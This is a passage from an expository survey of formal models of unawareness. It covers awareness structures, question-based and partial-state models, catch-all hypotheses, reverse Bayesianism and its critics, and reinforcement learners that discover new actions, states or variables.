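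But suppose the buyer must pay a tax of $1 a share. A buyer who sees a firm worth exactly $100 would no longer want it, so the owner can tell from her offer that she is not indifferent. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved that, in finite models with suitable common probabilities, the agents cannot share this kind of certainty that both *strictly* prefer to trade. Schipper concludes that even a tiny transaction cost rules out trade based purely on differences in awareness. He also takes the result as an answer to the suspicion that models of unawareness can explain any behaviour.

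### Awareness as a set of questions

The economist Jing Li's *product models*, published in 2009, start with a list of every relevant yes-or-no question. A state is a complete set of answers. At each state the agent has some of the questions in mind, and the agent's own state space consists of every combination of answers to those questions. The agent is aware of an event if it has in mind all the questions needed to describe it.

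The full list of questions for the firm is "Does the lawsuit come?" and "Does the innovation succeed?". The owner has only the lawsuit question, so his state space contains two states, one for each answer, and he cannot ask about the innovation. Li's published model covers one agent, and an unpublished extension covers several. In the extension, the owner's picture of the buyer can include only questions he has in mind. She does not have the lawsuit question, so he pictures her with no questions and a single state, as in the lattice.

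Here the observer writes a complete list of questions and marks those that each agent has, but it is hard to know that the list is complete. A designer who had never thought of drug interactions would leave the question about other medicines off both the full list and the patient form, and the model would then show no unawareness.

Li's models also contain implicit knowledge, because they list the full states consistent with all of an agent's information, including information on questions the agent is not asking. Suppose the owner has an unread report in his files which proves that the innovation works. If the modeller counts the report as part of the owner's information, it rules out the states without the innovation, and the owner implicitly knows that the innovation works. He does not know this explicitly, because he does not have the question in mind. Whether it makes sense to call this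 knowledge is the same dispute as before. In 2012 Sander Heinsalu proved that Li's single-agent models can express the same things as awareness structures in which awareness depends only on basic statements.

### States that leave matters open

Holliday's *partial-state model* places vague and specific descriptions of the world in a single ordered collection. He calls these descriptions possibilities, and says that one possibility *refines* another if it adds detail. His rules apply directly to the sale of the firm, though he does not discuss it. The least detailed possibility leaves both the lawsuit and the innovation open. Four possibilities settle one of the two matters, and another four settle both, for a total of nine.

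An event holds at a possibility only if that possibility is detailed enough to settle it. At the coarsest possibility, neither "the lawsuit comes" nor "the lawsuit does not come" holds, but "the lawsuit comes or it does not" does, because every way of adding the missing detail makes one of the two true. Events therefore follow ordinary logic, unlike events in the lattice.

Each possibility comes with a list of the possibilities that the agent can entertain there. The owner's list contains "lawsuit", "no lawsuit" and the coarsest possibility. To be aware of an event, he must be able to reach, from every possibility on his list, the least detailed refinements in which the event holds and those in which it fails. He can reach both "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" from the coarsest possibility, so he is aware of the lawsuit. He cannot reach "innovation" or "no innovation", because neither is on his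 list, so he is unaware of the innovation.

This simple version has the awkward consequence that the owner knows he is unaware of the innovation. He is unaware of it at all nine possibilities, so his unawareness is the trivial event that always holds, and Holliday's agents always know the trivial event. Holliday would reply that the owner can know this event without understanding any sentence about the innovation. A modeller who wants to distinguish the owner's unawareness from the trivial event can split each of the four most detailed possibilities in two, according to whether the owner has the innovation in mind. His unawareness then holds at some possibilities and not at others, though he cannot entertain that distinction. Holliday's version of the Watson story also draws this distinction, since Watson becomes aware of the barking if the dog barks. With the split, the observer must describe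 both what the owner now lacks and what he would have in mind if he were aware.

Holliday also separates awareness from knowledge more sharply than the lattice model does. In the lattice model, Modica and Rustichini's double-ignorance definition holds, so an agent's knowledge determines what it is aware of. Holliday constructs two agents with identical knowledge and beliefs, only one of which is aware of every event, so in his model even both together do not determine awareness.

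He makes a related point with two versions of Watson on the silent night. In one, Watson's information leaves open whether the dog barked. In the other, it rules out barking, so he would know the dog had not barked if he thought about it. Watson is not thinking about the dog in either version, so his explicit knowledge is the same in both.

### Matching the models to the two failures

The lattice and Li's question lists best describe a system that lacks a variable. In the lattice, the drug system without a medicine field is limited to states from a poorer space, and adding the field moves it to a richer one. Li's version especially suits software that works from a form, because each yes-or-no field corresponds to one question. Neither model requires the system to have hidden knowledge about the patient's medicines, so Schipper's objection does not apply.

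Representing an unused variable requires a model in which the agent can have information that it does not use. Awareness structures allow this, and with Kubono and Tojo's amendment, a conclusion the agent could have reached does not automatically count as explicit knowledge. Li's and Holliday's models can represent either failure, depending on what information the modeller gives the agent.

The lattice is less suitable here. Schipper notes that a modeller could define implicit knowledge in it by translating the agent's possible states back into the richest space. But the owner's two states would translate into all four states of that space, with and without the innovation, so he would have no implicit knowledge of the innovation, even with the report in his files. *The Unawareness Bibliography*, which Schipper maintains, lists a later paper on implicit knowledge in unawareness structures,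 by Belardinelli and Schipper (2024).

Different failures may also need different rules for awareness. Elliott's rules cover what an agent can entertain, so they suit an absent variable. An unused variable needs rules about attention, and Elliott sees no strong reason to think that an agent who attends to two events also attends to their conjunction.

None of the four constructions describes a failure in the step from knowledge to decision, where a system states a relevant fact and then decides as if it were false. In the medication-safety tests, language models often wrote down a patient detail and then did not use it. It would be strange to leave that detail out of a model's awareness set when the model has just written it down.

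## Suspecting that something is missing, and learning what it is

The owner of the firm can wonder whether the buyer has seen something he has missed, even though he cannot wonder about the innovation itself. *Awareness of unawareness* means believing that one's model leaves something out without being able to say what. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) gives the example of primary-care physicians, who know that specialists are aware of things that they themselves are not, and that these things could improve a patient's treatment.

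### Knowing that there is something

Under KU introspection, no one can know that they are unaware of a particular event, such as the innovation. But the owner can know that there is something he is unaware of. That claim mentions nothing in particular, so he can have every part of it in mind.

Logicians express "there is something" with a *quantifier*, a symbol that ranges over a collection of items without naming any. Halpern and Rêgo added quantifiers to awareness structures in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2006). But under the usual assumptions about knowledge, no agent in their logic could be unsure whether it was aware of everything. All states shared one language, and an agent was aware of the same sentences in every state it considered possible. If the language contained a sentence the agent was unaware of, the agent was unaware of it in all those states, and so it knew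 that it was missing something.

In the 2009 version, each state has its own language. Suppose a doctor has only the patient's kidneys in mind and considers two states possible. One state's language describes only kidneys, and the other's also describes an interacting medicine. The doctor is aware of the same sentences in both states but is missing something only in the second, so she is unsure whether she is missing anything.

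Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, does something similar for the lattice of state spaces, which contains events rather than sentences. He gives each state a *domain of discourse*, a set of events that includes everything the state's own space can express and may include more, and the quantifier ranges over this whole set. Schipper recalls attending economics seminars as an undergraduate in Bonn. He could not have said what would make the speakers' statements true or false, but he could tell that other people understood them, and he concluded that he was unaware of many things. In his model, KU introspection and AU introspection still hold for every particular event, so suspecting that something is missing does not require a weaker notion of unawareness.

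Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, reaches a conclusion that sounds incompatible with this: an agent cannot know whether she knows everything. The proof assumes only that knowledge is true and monotonic, meaning that an agent knows whatever follows from an event she knows. Suppose an agent knew ¬K(S), the event that she does not know the full state space S. Because knowledge is true, she would not know S. But ¬K(S) is a subset of S, so by monotonicity she would know S, which is a contradiction.

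The theorem does not conflict with the quantified models, because Rathke uses no quantifiers and represents incomplete knowledge as a failure to know S. This condition is extreme because, under monotonicity, an agent that does not know S knows nothing. The doctor in the example knows plenty about kidneys, so Rathke's remarks about learning are more relevant to her. An agent who learns of a new event can know that she did not know everything before, but she does not learn from the discovery whether anything is still missing.

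### "None of the above"

A simpler way to allow for the unforeseen is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, "none of the above", to an ordinary probability model. In a discussion published in 1962 and excerpted in *G.A. Barnard* (2014), the statistician Dennis Lindley suggested that his probability for unlisted hypotheses might be ε, the letter mathematicians use for a small quantity. George Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance". He added that the probabilities of the listed hypotheses depend on ε.

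Choosing ε is not the only difficulty. To learn from data, a Bayesian also needs each hypothesis's *likelihood*, the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis "none of the above" does not determine one.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) illustrates this with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵ (one in ten billion) for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ (0.00032) for a careless one. If she started with even odds, she should now consider the careless kitchen about 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one.

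But the result is improbable under either hypothesis, so she might suspect another explanation. Suppose she had reserved a probability of 1% for a catch-all, "none of the above", and split the rest evenly between the two hypotheses. If five positive tests have a likelihood of 0 under the catch-all, the probability of the careless kitchen rises to almost 100%. If they have a likelihood of 1, it falls to about 1.6%. She can't tell from the description "none of the above" which figure is closer to correct.

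Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave both the catch-all's initial probability and its likelihood unspecified. The inspector can no longer calculate a definite probability for any hypothesis. But the unknown terms cancel when she compares two hypotheses she has listed, so the ratio of 3.2 million still holds. When she thinks of contaminated test strips, which would make every test positive, she takes that hypothesis out of the catch-all. If she treats the three listed hypotheses as equally probable before the tests, contaminated strips now account for about 99.97% of their combined probability, while the catch-all's probability remains unknown.

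*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that, with this flexibility, the proposal loses a standard guarantee that a Bayesian's beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis. The paper also offers a modified version of the proposal that keeps a form of the guarantee.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson question whether an agent can make sense of a catch-all such as "everything else." It seems to require a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the listed ones, and an unaware agent doesn't have one. They accept that an agent might entertain a vague proposition of this kind but see no proof that rationality requires it.

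The philosopher Chloé de Canson replies in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that people can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing its content. For example, someone who has never heard of short stories might receive a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature, and reasonably think that it is probably neither a novel nor a poetry collection. De Canson also doubts that catch-alls such as "something else" are unusually obscure. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory of physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand those two no better than the catch-all.

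These examples show that a catch-all can sometimes have a reasonable probability. They help the food inspector less, because she can know that unforeseen explanations are common without knowing how probable five positive tests would be if one of them were true.

Past surprises are another possible guide. Steele and Stefánsson cite a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that bases the catch-all's probability on the agent's past experience of missing things. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models a person who samples objects one after another and has beliefs about whether the next will be of a new kind. Such a record may indicate how often surprises come, but not what they will be. Forecasters who list ways they might be wrong move specific possibilities out of the catch-all, but some of it always remains.

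### Paying to delay a choice

Awareness of unawareness can show up in behaviour. *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont, 2017) describes Hal, who wants a new smartphone in six months and must tell his mother today which one to buy. If Hal is only unsure about future prices, he can leave her a *contingent plan*, a set of instructions such as "buy phone x if it costs less than phone y, and otherwise buy y". If he suspects that there will be phones he has never heard of, he can't write instructions that are sure to pick the best one. He would rather wait, even if he has to give something up to do so.

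Piermont proves that a fully aware agent is always willing to commit to some contingent plan. An agent that is not fully aware may prefer delay to every plan, even when delay carries a penalty. Any agent with that preference must be *introspectively unaware*, meaning that it is unaware of something and is aware of this fact. Ordinary uncertainty cannot produce this preference, because a plan can specify a choice for every outcome the agent is uncertain about.

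Testing for this preference raises the same problem as the contracts that mentioned a lawsuit, since naming an unfamiliar phone would make Hal aware of it. Piermont avoids this by having Hal write the plan himself, so the researcher never has to mention anything Hal has not thought of. Hal also names the smallest payment for which he would commit to the plan. The researcher then draws a random amount. If it is at least as large as the payment Hal named, Hal receives that amount and the plan becomes binding. Otherwise he waits. Hal does best by answering honestly, so he would name zero if he were willing to commit for free.

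The test detects only agents that suspect a gap. The drug system without a medicine field would commit to a plan immediately, just as a fully aware system would. The theorem also assumes that the agent can write any plan it can describe. People might pay to delay simply because a long list of instructions is tedious to write.

### Surprise in a causal model

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents who are mistaken about cause and effect. A *causal model* consists of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. The agent assigns probabilities to several such models, acts by setting the value of a variable, and observes some of the consequences.

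One of their examples is a version of the story of a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. The snake population is 1 without the bounty, and the governor expects it to fall to 0 with it. He values the outcome without the bounty at −2 and the outcome he expects with it at −1, which is the cost of the bounty, so he introduces it. But people start breeding cobras to collect the money, and some of the snakes escape. The population rises to 2 and the governor's payoff is −5. His model treated breeding as irrelevant, so it gave this outcome a probability of zero.

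Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an event of probability zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore use a *conditional probability system*, which specifies what the agent would believe even after observations it considers impossible. The governor need not know these fallback beliefs in advance, because they are the analyst's description of how he would react. After the surprise, he adopts a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty. In this example, however, the analyst has already put the correct model into the governor's fallback beliefs, so the formalism describes how his choices change once he thinks of breeding, but not how he comes to think of it.

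A wrong model can also survive indefinitely. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual every morning because its members are certain the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises every day, as they expect. Skipping the ritual once would refute their model, but they see no reason to try, because they are certain it would be disastrous.

People who suspected that their model was incomplete might take the risk. To represent such an agent, Halpern and colleagues add two quantities. The number v* is the value the agent places on learning something unforeseeable, and ξ(a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that action *a* will produce a surprise. If V(a) is the value the agent expects from the action and later choices when no surprise occurs, the total value of the action is

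ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × V(a).

Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 and cannot produce a surprise. An experiment is worth only 4 if nothing surprising happens, but has a 20% chance of a surprise, which the agent values at v*. The experiment's expected value is 0.2v* + 3.2, so the agent prefers it only if v* is above 34. If the familiar action were worth 5, v* would only need to be above 9. Halpern and colleagues note that novelty becomes attractive when the known options are poor. The agent revises its estimate of the chance of surprise as it observes more.

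Unlike a catch-all, this method doesn't require a likelihood for every possible observation, but the agent still has to get v* and ξ from somewhere. Halpern and colleagues call v* the agent's "best guess". A large enough guess could justify almost any experiment that might produce a surprise, while a governor who remembered the cobras might choose a low one and avoid surprises altogether. Reinforcement learners that can discover new states or actions face a similar choice between familiar rewards and exploration.

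### Keeping the old ratios

When the missing possibility comes to mind, the agent has to give it a probability and adjust the others. Bayes' rule does not cover this *awareness growth* because it only moves probability among existing possibilities.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called *reverse Bayesianism*. It says that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old events should stay the same. If P is the old probability and P⁺ the new one, then

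P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

for old events A and B with positive probability. Steele and Stefánsson apply the rule only to simple, incompatible propositions. Without some such restriction it would also fix the ratio between "rain" and "no rain", leaving the probability of rain unchanged even when the agent adds a new kind of dry weather. The name reflects a symmetry with ordinary learning. A Bayesian who rules out some states keeps the ratios among those that remain, and a reverse Bayesian keeps the ratios among the old states when new ones arrive.

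*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) includes a weather example in which the rule works well. Someone gives a probability of 0.4 to rain and cold, and 0.1 to snow and cold, with the other 0.5 spread over other kinds of weather. It then occurs to them that it might be misty instead. If they give mist a probability of 0.2, the old probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 0.32 for rain and cold and 0.08 for snow and cold, so the ratio between them is still four to one. This seems right because the thought of mist gives no reason to change the relative probabilities of rain and snow.

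The 0.2 did not come from the rule. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose an extra assumption that narrows them down.

Adding mist is an *expansion*, because mist is incompatible with everything on the old list. In a *refinement*, the agent splits old possibilities into finer ones, for example by noticing that the weather may or may not be humid. If cold and cloudy weather had a probability of 0.2, that 0.2 is divided between its humid and dry versions.

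### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson give an example of a refinement that should change the old ratios. You are wondering whether tonight's film at the cinema is a thriller or a comedy. It will be in French or German, and you then realise that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so likely to choose a film with easy language, which you associate with thrillers.

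Suppose you gave thriller and comedy a probability of 0.5 each. You now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and think a film is a thriller with probability 0.7 if its language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the probability of a comedy becomes 0.38. Reverse Bayesianism would keep both at 0.5, although you have a good reason to change them.

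The rule can also fail in an expansion. Someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees the partner enter a friend's house, and concludes that the partner and the friend are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party. This new explanation makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship.

Mahtani's objection uses two cases that start with the same probabilities. In one, you are staying in a flat where a landlord lives with his tenant, Bob, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You then realise there might be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You assume the tails side always shows a lion, then learn some coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives the probability of each possibility before and after the discovery, assuming the new possibility receives 0.2.

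| Case | Possibility | Before | Sensible probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | The landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shower | Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shower | Another tenant is singing | not considered | 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin | Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Coin | Tails with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 |

In the shower case, the landlord and Bob should remain equally probable, so the probability that a tenant is singing rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Heads and tails should also remain equally probable in the coin case, so only the lion becomes less probable. Applying reverse Bayesianism to every old proposition gives neither answer. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both started at 0.5, so they would have to remain equal, and the probability that another tenant is singing would have to be zero.

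In other work, Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to pairs of propositions for which the discovery is *evidentially irrelevant*. Roughly, the new possibility must either be incompatible with both propositions or favour neither. The restricted rule gives the right answer for the shower. But Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so the rule still keeps those two equally probable and makes tails more probable than heads. Mahtani acknowledges that Steele and Stefánsson did not design their restriction for cases like these. She concludes that no formal restriction could handle both cases, because they have the same form.

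Mahtani thinks the difference lies in attitudes you already had toward the possibility you were not considering. If you discovered another tenant on your first visit to what looks like communal housing, you would be mildly surprised. If Bob and his landlord were old friends whose small flat you knew well, you would be astonished. A model that gives you no earlier attitude toward the other tenant cannot explain why your reactions differ.

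This explanation fits an unused variable much better than an absent one. You have the concept of another tenant and could have estimated the chance as soon as someone asked. Mahtani does not try to explain cases involving radically new concepts.

### Can the rule be saved?

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that the propositions themselves change. "They are having an affair" might change its meaning once you think of surprise parties, so its probability can change too. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, and Mahtani warns that the rule would have no content if every discovery produced an entirely new set of propositions. A defender can also reply that the cinemagoer is merely correcting careless reasoning, since the owner's simple-mindedness was already a reason to expect an undemanding film. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the cinemagoer had most of the premises but lacked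 a necessary link, the idea that language can vary in difficulty.

A more promising defence divides the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) formalises this by separating the expansion of awareness from ordinary conditioning on evidence. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the conditioning changes nothing. The split makes sense when unexpected evidence, such as the sight of a coin with Stonehenge on it, prompted the discovery. It's less convincing when a thought simply occurs to someone. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing then explains the second step. Mahtani adds that the second step cannot be conditioning if the first gave the new possibility a probability of zero, since conditioning never raises a probability from zero.

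Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates two stages. The agent's awareness changes first, and the agent then extends its beliefs to the new possibilities. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. In the shower case, for example, the agent would first have to settle whether the other tenant adds to the list of singers or subdivides "a tenant is singing". This makes the rule easier to defend but moves much of the difficulty into the first stage.

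Economists have also loosened the rule. Karni himself, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), allows a discovery to rule out states that the agent previously considered possible. Schipper (2025) considers an agent who is slightly unsure of her initial probabilities. She has several candidate sets of probabilities, updates each by reverse Bayesianism, and acts on the one she then trusts most. A discovery can make her switch sets, so she may appear to break the rule even though she follows it within each set.

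Steele and Stefánsson also test a weaker principle, *Awareness Rigidity*, under which the agent's new probabilities, conditional on the old list of possibilities being complete, should equal its old probabilities. For example, after the agent thinks of mist, its probability for rain given no mist should equal its earlier probability for rain. In a refinement, the old list was already complete, so the principle requires every old probability to stay the same and fails in the cinema case. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether an agent can rationally violate it in an expansion. They conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it does not.

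A discovery can affect an agent's suspicion that more is missing. In the model in *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020), becoming aware of something can reduce uncertainty, because the agent learns about its own unawareness, or increase it, because the agent may not know how to interpret the new idea.

Piermont's example of Hal shows how this can matter to someone else. Hal's mother, Avril, wants to hire him to write a program, and he is willing to use C++ or Java, depending on circumstances that will soon become clear. Avril knows that in one of those circumstances a third language, Haskell, would be better for both of them. But if she mentions it, Hal may realise how little he knows about programming and begin to imagine what else he could learn and build on his own. He might then turn the job down, so she doesn't mention Haskell.

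## Learning agents that start without some states, actions or variables

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers usually describe its task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* picks an action for each state, and the learner tries to find a policy with a high average reward. It usually has to learn the probabilities and rewards by trial and error, but a standard learner starts with the full list of actions and can tell all the relevant states apart. Researchers have built learners that lack some of this starting knowledge and studied when they can make up for it.

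### Searching for unknown actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies a learner that is unaware of some of the actions available to it. The paper treats missing states as an easier problem, because a learner that lands in a new state can start trying actions there, but it can't try an action it is unaware of.

They therefore add a special *explore* action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. The *discovery probability* D(j, t) is the chance that the learner's t-th exploration in a state succeeds, given that j actions remain to be found there and the first t − 1 explorations all failed. This probability can rise with repeated failures, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone and has less surface left to check each time. It stays constant if the learner tests random candidates from a fixed set. It can fall, as when a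 mathematician becomes discouraged about finding a proof.

The learner succeeds if its average reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible using all actions, including those it has not yet found, except with a small chosen probability δ. Whether it can succeed depends on D(1, t), the discovery probability when only one action is missing. Let Ψ(T) be the sum of D(1, t) over the first T explorations. If Ψ(T) grows without limit, an algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. If Ψ(T) stays below a finite limit and no single exploration is certain to find the missing action, no algorithm can guarantee it.

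The speed of learning depends on how fast Ψ(T) grows. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) show in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* that learning in *polynomial time* is possible if and only if Ψ(T) ≥ m₁ ln T + m₂ for some constants m₁ > 0 and m₂. Polynomial time means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and 1/δ. If Ψ(T) grows only as fast as ln(ln T), learning takes exponential time.

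The sum matters because the chance that T explorations all fail is the product of the terms 1 − D(1, t). This product shrinks to zero if Ψ(T) grows without limit, and otherwise levels off above zero. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the product is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which simplifies to (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)). The chance of failure is then 54.5% after 10 explorations and 50.05% after 1,000, and it never falls below one half. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which simplifies to 1/(T + 1), so 99 explorations reduce the chance of failure to 1%. The table adds two more cases.

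| D(1, t) | Chance that t explorations all fail | Explorations needed to reduce it to 1% | Near-optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)) | No number is enough | Impossible to guarantee |
| 1/((t + 1) ln(t + 1)) | About 0.23/ln t | More than 10 billion | Takes exponential time |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | 99 | Takes polynomial time |
| 0.05 | 0.95ᵗ | 90 | Takes polynomial time |

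In the impossible case, knowing that exactly one action is missing and what reward it brings does not help the learner. Similarly, a mathematician can know what a proof would be worth without having any idea how to construct it.

When learning is possible, the algorithm URMAX achieves it. URMAX extends an earlier algorithm, RMAX, which assumes that any action it has not tried often enough brings the highest possible reward. RMAX therefore either earns a good reward or learns something new. URMAX treats exploration in the same optimistic way until it has explored a state K₀ times. It then assigns exploration there a reward of minus infinity, so it never explores that state again. K₀ is the smallest number for which Ψ(K₀) ≥ ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states. With 100 states and δ = 5%, K₀ is 180 if the discovery probability is always 0.05, and about 12,000 if it is 1/(t + 1). URMAX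 does not need to be given the number of states or actions. It starts with low guesses and never stops raising them, because it cannot detect when they are high enough.

The learner must already suspect that actions are missing. Halpern and colleagues set aside learners without this suspicion, which would carry on with the actions they have. URMAX also needs the function D as an input, so the learner must quantify its suspicion. An overestimate of D would make K₀ too small, and the learner would stop exploring too soon. The environment supplies the missing action, but the theory does not explain how exploration produces it.

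Rong and colleagues filled in that step for a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joint motors, which had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge. At the finer of two settings, the robot had about 282 billion possible half-second movements. It counted as aware of a movement only if someone had programmed it in or the robot had tested it without falling. A 24-hour blind search at this setting found 89 useful movements. Another run, with finer ankle positions and hints from a person, such as the directions in which joints move in human walking, found 180 and produced faster walking. Bad hints made the robot do worse than blind search. The best gait went backwards. A simpler method that repeated single useful movements found only one stable gait, at less than a tenth of the speed.

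These results come from a single run of each kind. The robot's unawareness was also rather mild, because it could build all 282 billion movements from joint positions it already represented and only had to learn which were useful. The drug system could not get a medicine field from the same kind of search, because no combination of age, kidney function and allergies amounts to one.

### Landing in an unknown state

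In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) keep the actions fixed and let the set of known states grow. They call this the first mathematical model of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning, although the earlier work on unknown actions also allowed for unknown states.

The learner works in episodes of H steps and always begins in the same state. It keeps a table of estimated *values* for the known states. A state's value is the total reward the learner expects from there until the end of the episode. When it reaches a state that isn't in the table, it gives that state the average value of the known ones. If the known states have values of 2, 4 and 6, the new state starts at 4, and the learner later revises that estimate from experience.

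The learner chooses actions by their upper estimates, which are meant to be at least as high as the true values. If an upper estimate is too low, the learner may avoid a good state and never discover its mistake. Averaging avoids this problem only if unknown states are no better than average. Zhu and colleagues assume this in their *homeland condition*, which requires that, with high probability, the average value of the known states is at least as high as the value of any unknown state. They compare the learner to a spacecraft leaving its home planet for places that are mostly worse.

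This is a strong assumption. In the example above, it rules out an unknown state worth 10, the kind of discovery that makes exploration worthwhile. The condition applies again after every discovery, so the average true value of the known states can never rise. It allows unknown states to be terrible, but the learner will at first treat a terrible state as an average one. That may be acceptable in a simulation that restarts after each episode, but not when treating a patient. The algorithm starts the home states at H, the highest total reward it allows for in an episode. Giving new states the same value should keep the upper estimates valid without a homeland condition, though it might lead to more exploration.

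*Regret* is the total reward the learner misses over T episodes, compared with an optimal policy that covers every state from the start. With S states and A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Zhu and colleagues prove that regret is very likely to be at most

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T.

The first two terms are the bound for the same algorithm when it knows all the states, and the third is the extra loss from starting without some of them. All three grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Zhu and colleagues say that the bound matches the best existing methods. But the third term is larger than the first unless H ≤ A/S, which requires at least as many actions as states. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, the first term is 1,000√T and the third is 10,000√T.

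The proof also assumes that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to every other state. For a million episodes of 10 steps, with a 5% allowance for failure, that minimum is about 1 in 2,400. The learner is then likely to reach any given hidden state by chance within the first 1,000 episodes, whatever it does. It does not need to suspect beforehand that the state exists, only to notice on reaching it that its table has no entry for it. Most real tasks have some states that can be reached only by a deliberate series of steps, and the guarantee does not cover such tasks.

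### Learning new variables from an expert

A learner can notice a new state only if it can distinguish that state from the old ones. If it lacks a variable, two different situations may look identical. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a barley farmer who has learned which seeds and fertiliser work best. One year the crop comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The farmer probably wouldn't have thought of a fungus just by planting more barley.

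In the simulations, a program plays an expert who knows the whole problem and is never wrong. If the learner has been doing badly, the expert may point out that a different action would have been better last time. The advice can introduce an action the learner has never considered, such as applying fungicide. To keep the advice short, the expert does not list all the circumstances that made the other action better. The learner provisionally assumes that the advice applies to every situation that looks the same.

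Suppose an expert who is always right tells the drug system that it should have withheld the antibiotic from one patient and, later, that it should have given the antibiotic to another. The system's records show the same age, kidney function and allergies for both. The expert's advice would be contradictory unless the patients differed in some way that the system does not record, so the system asks what the difference was. The expert answers "other medicines". A learner also asks for a missing variable when it receives different rewards in situations that look identical.

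The learner therefore need not suspect at the start that anything is missing. The contradiction gives it awareness of unawareness, because it then knows that it lacks a relevant variable but not which one. This reasoning works only because the expert never makes mistakes and the same state always brings the same reward. With a fallible expert or random rewards, the learner could attribute the contradiction to error or chance.

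The expert names the variable, and the simulation lets the learner observe its value from that point on. In real life, someone would still have to add the medicine field and fill it in. *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (2024) deals with part of this problem for a learner with a vision system. When a teacher uses an unfamiliar word, the learner creates a concept with empty sets of positive and negative examples. Once it has examples, it can use them to recognise the concept.

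After discovering a new variable, the learner must revise its beliefs about which variables influence which others. It cannot look up the new variable's past values, so it discards its old counts but keeps the relative probabilities they supported, an approach similar to reverse Bayesianism. Suppose it gave a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that only rainfall affects yield. After it learns about temperature, it might split that 0.6 into 0.54 for the same hypothesis and 0.06 for the hypothesis that both rainfall and temperature affect yield.

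Innes and colleagues tested this on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and so more than two million states. The learner started with two of the variables. It received 3,000 pieces of evidence, some from its own trials and some from the expert's messages, and the researchers repeated each simulation 100 times. The table shows the average reward that the final policy lost per decision on the problems where the learner did best and worst. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50.

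| Learner | Loss on best problem | Loss on worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never adds variables | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Adds variables but resets its beliefs each time | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Adds variables and keeps relative probabilities | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Has all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Learning new variables clearly improved the final policy, though it did not fully make up for starting without them. The gain in total reward was much smaller. On the best problem, the learner that added variables and kept its relative probabilities earned 70,043, while the learner that never added any earned 69,541, a difference of less than 1%. Total reward reflects mistakes made while learning, and each message from the expert used up a turn. When the expert stepped in much more readily, it sent up to 15 times as many messages, and total reward fell to 48,726.

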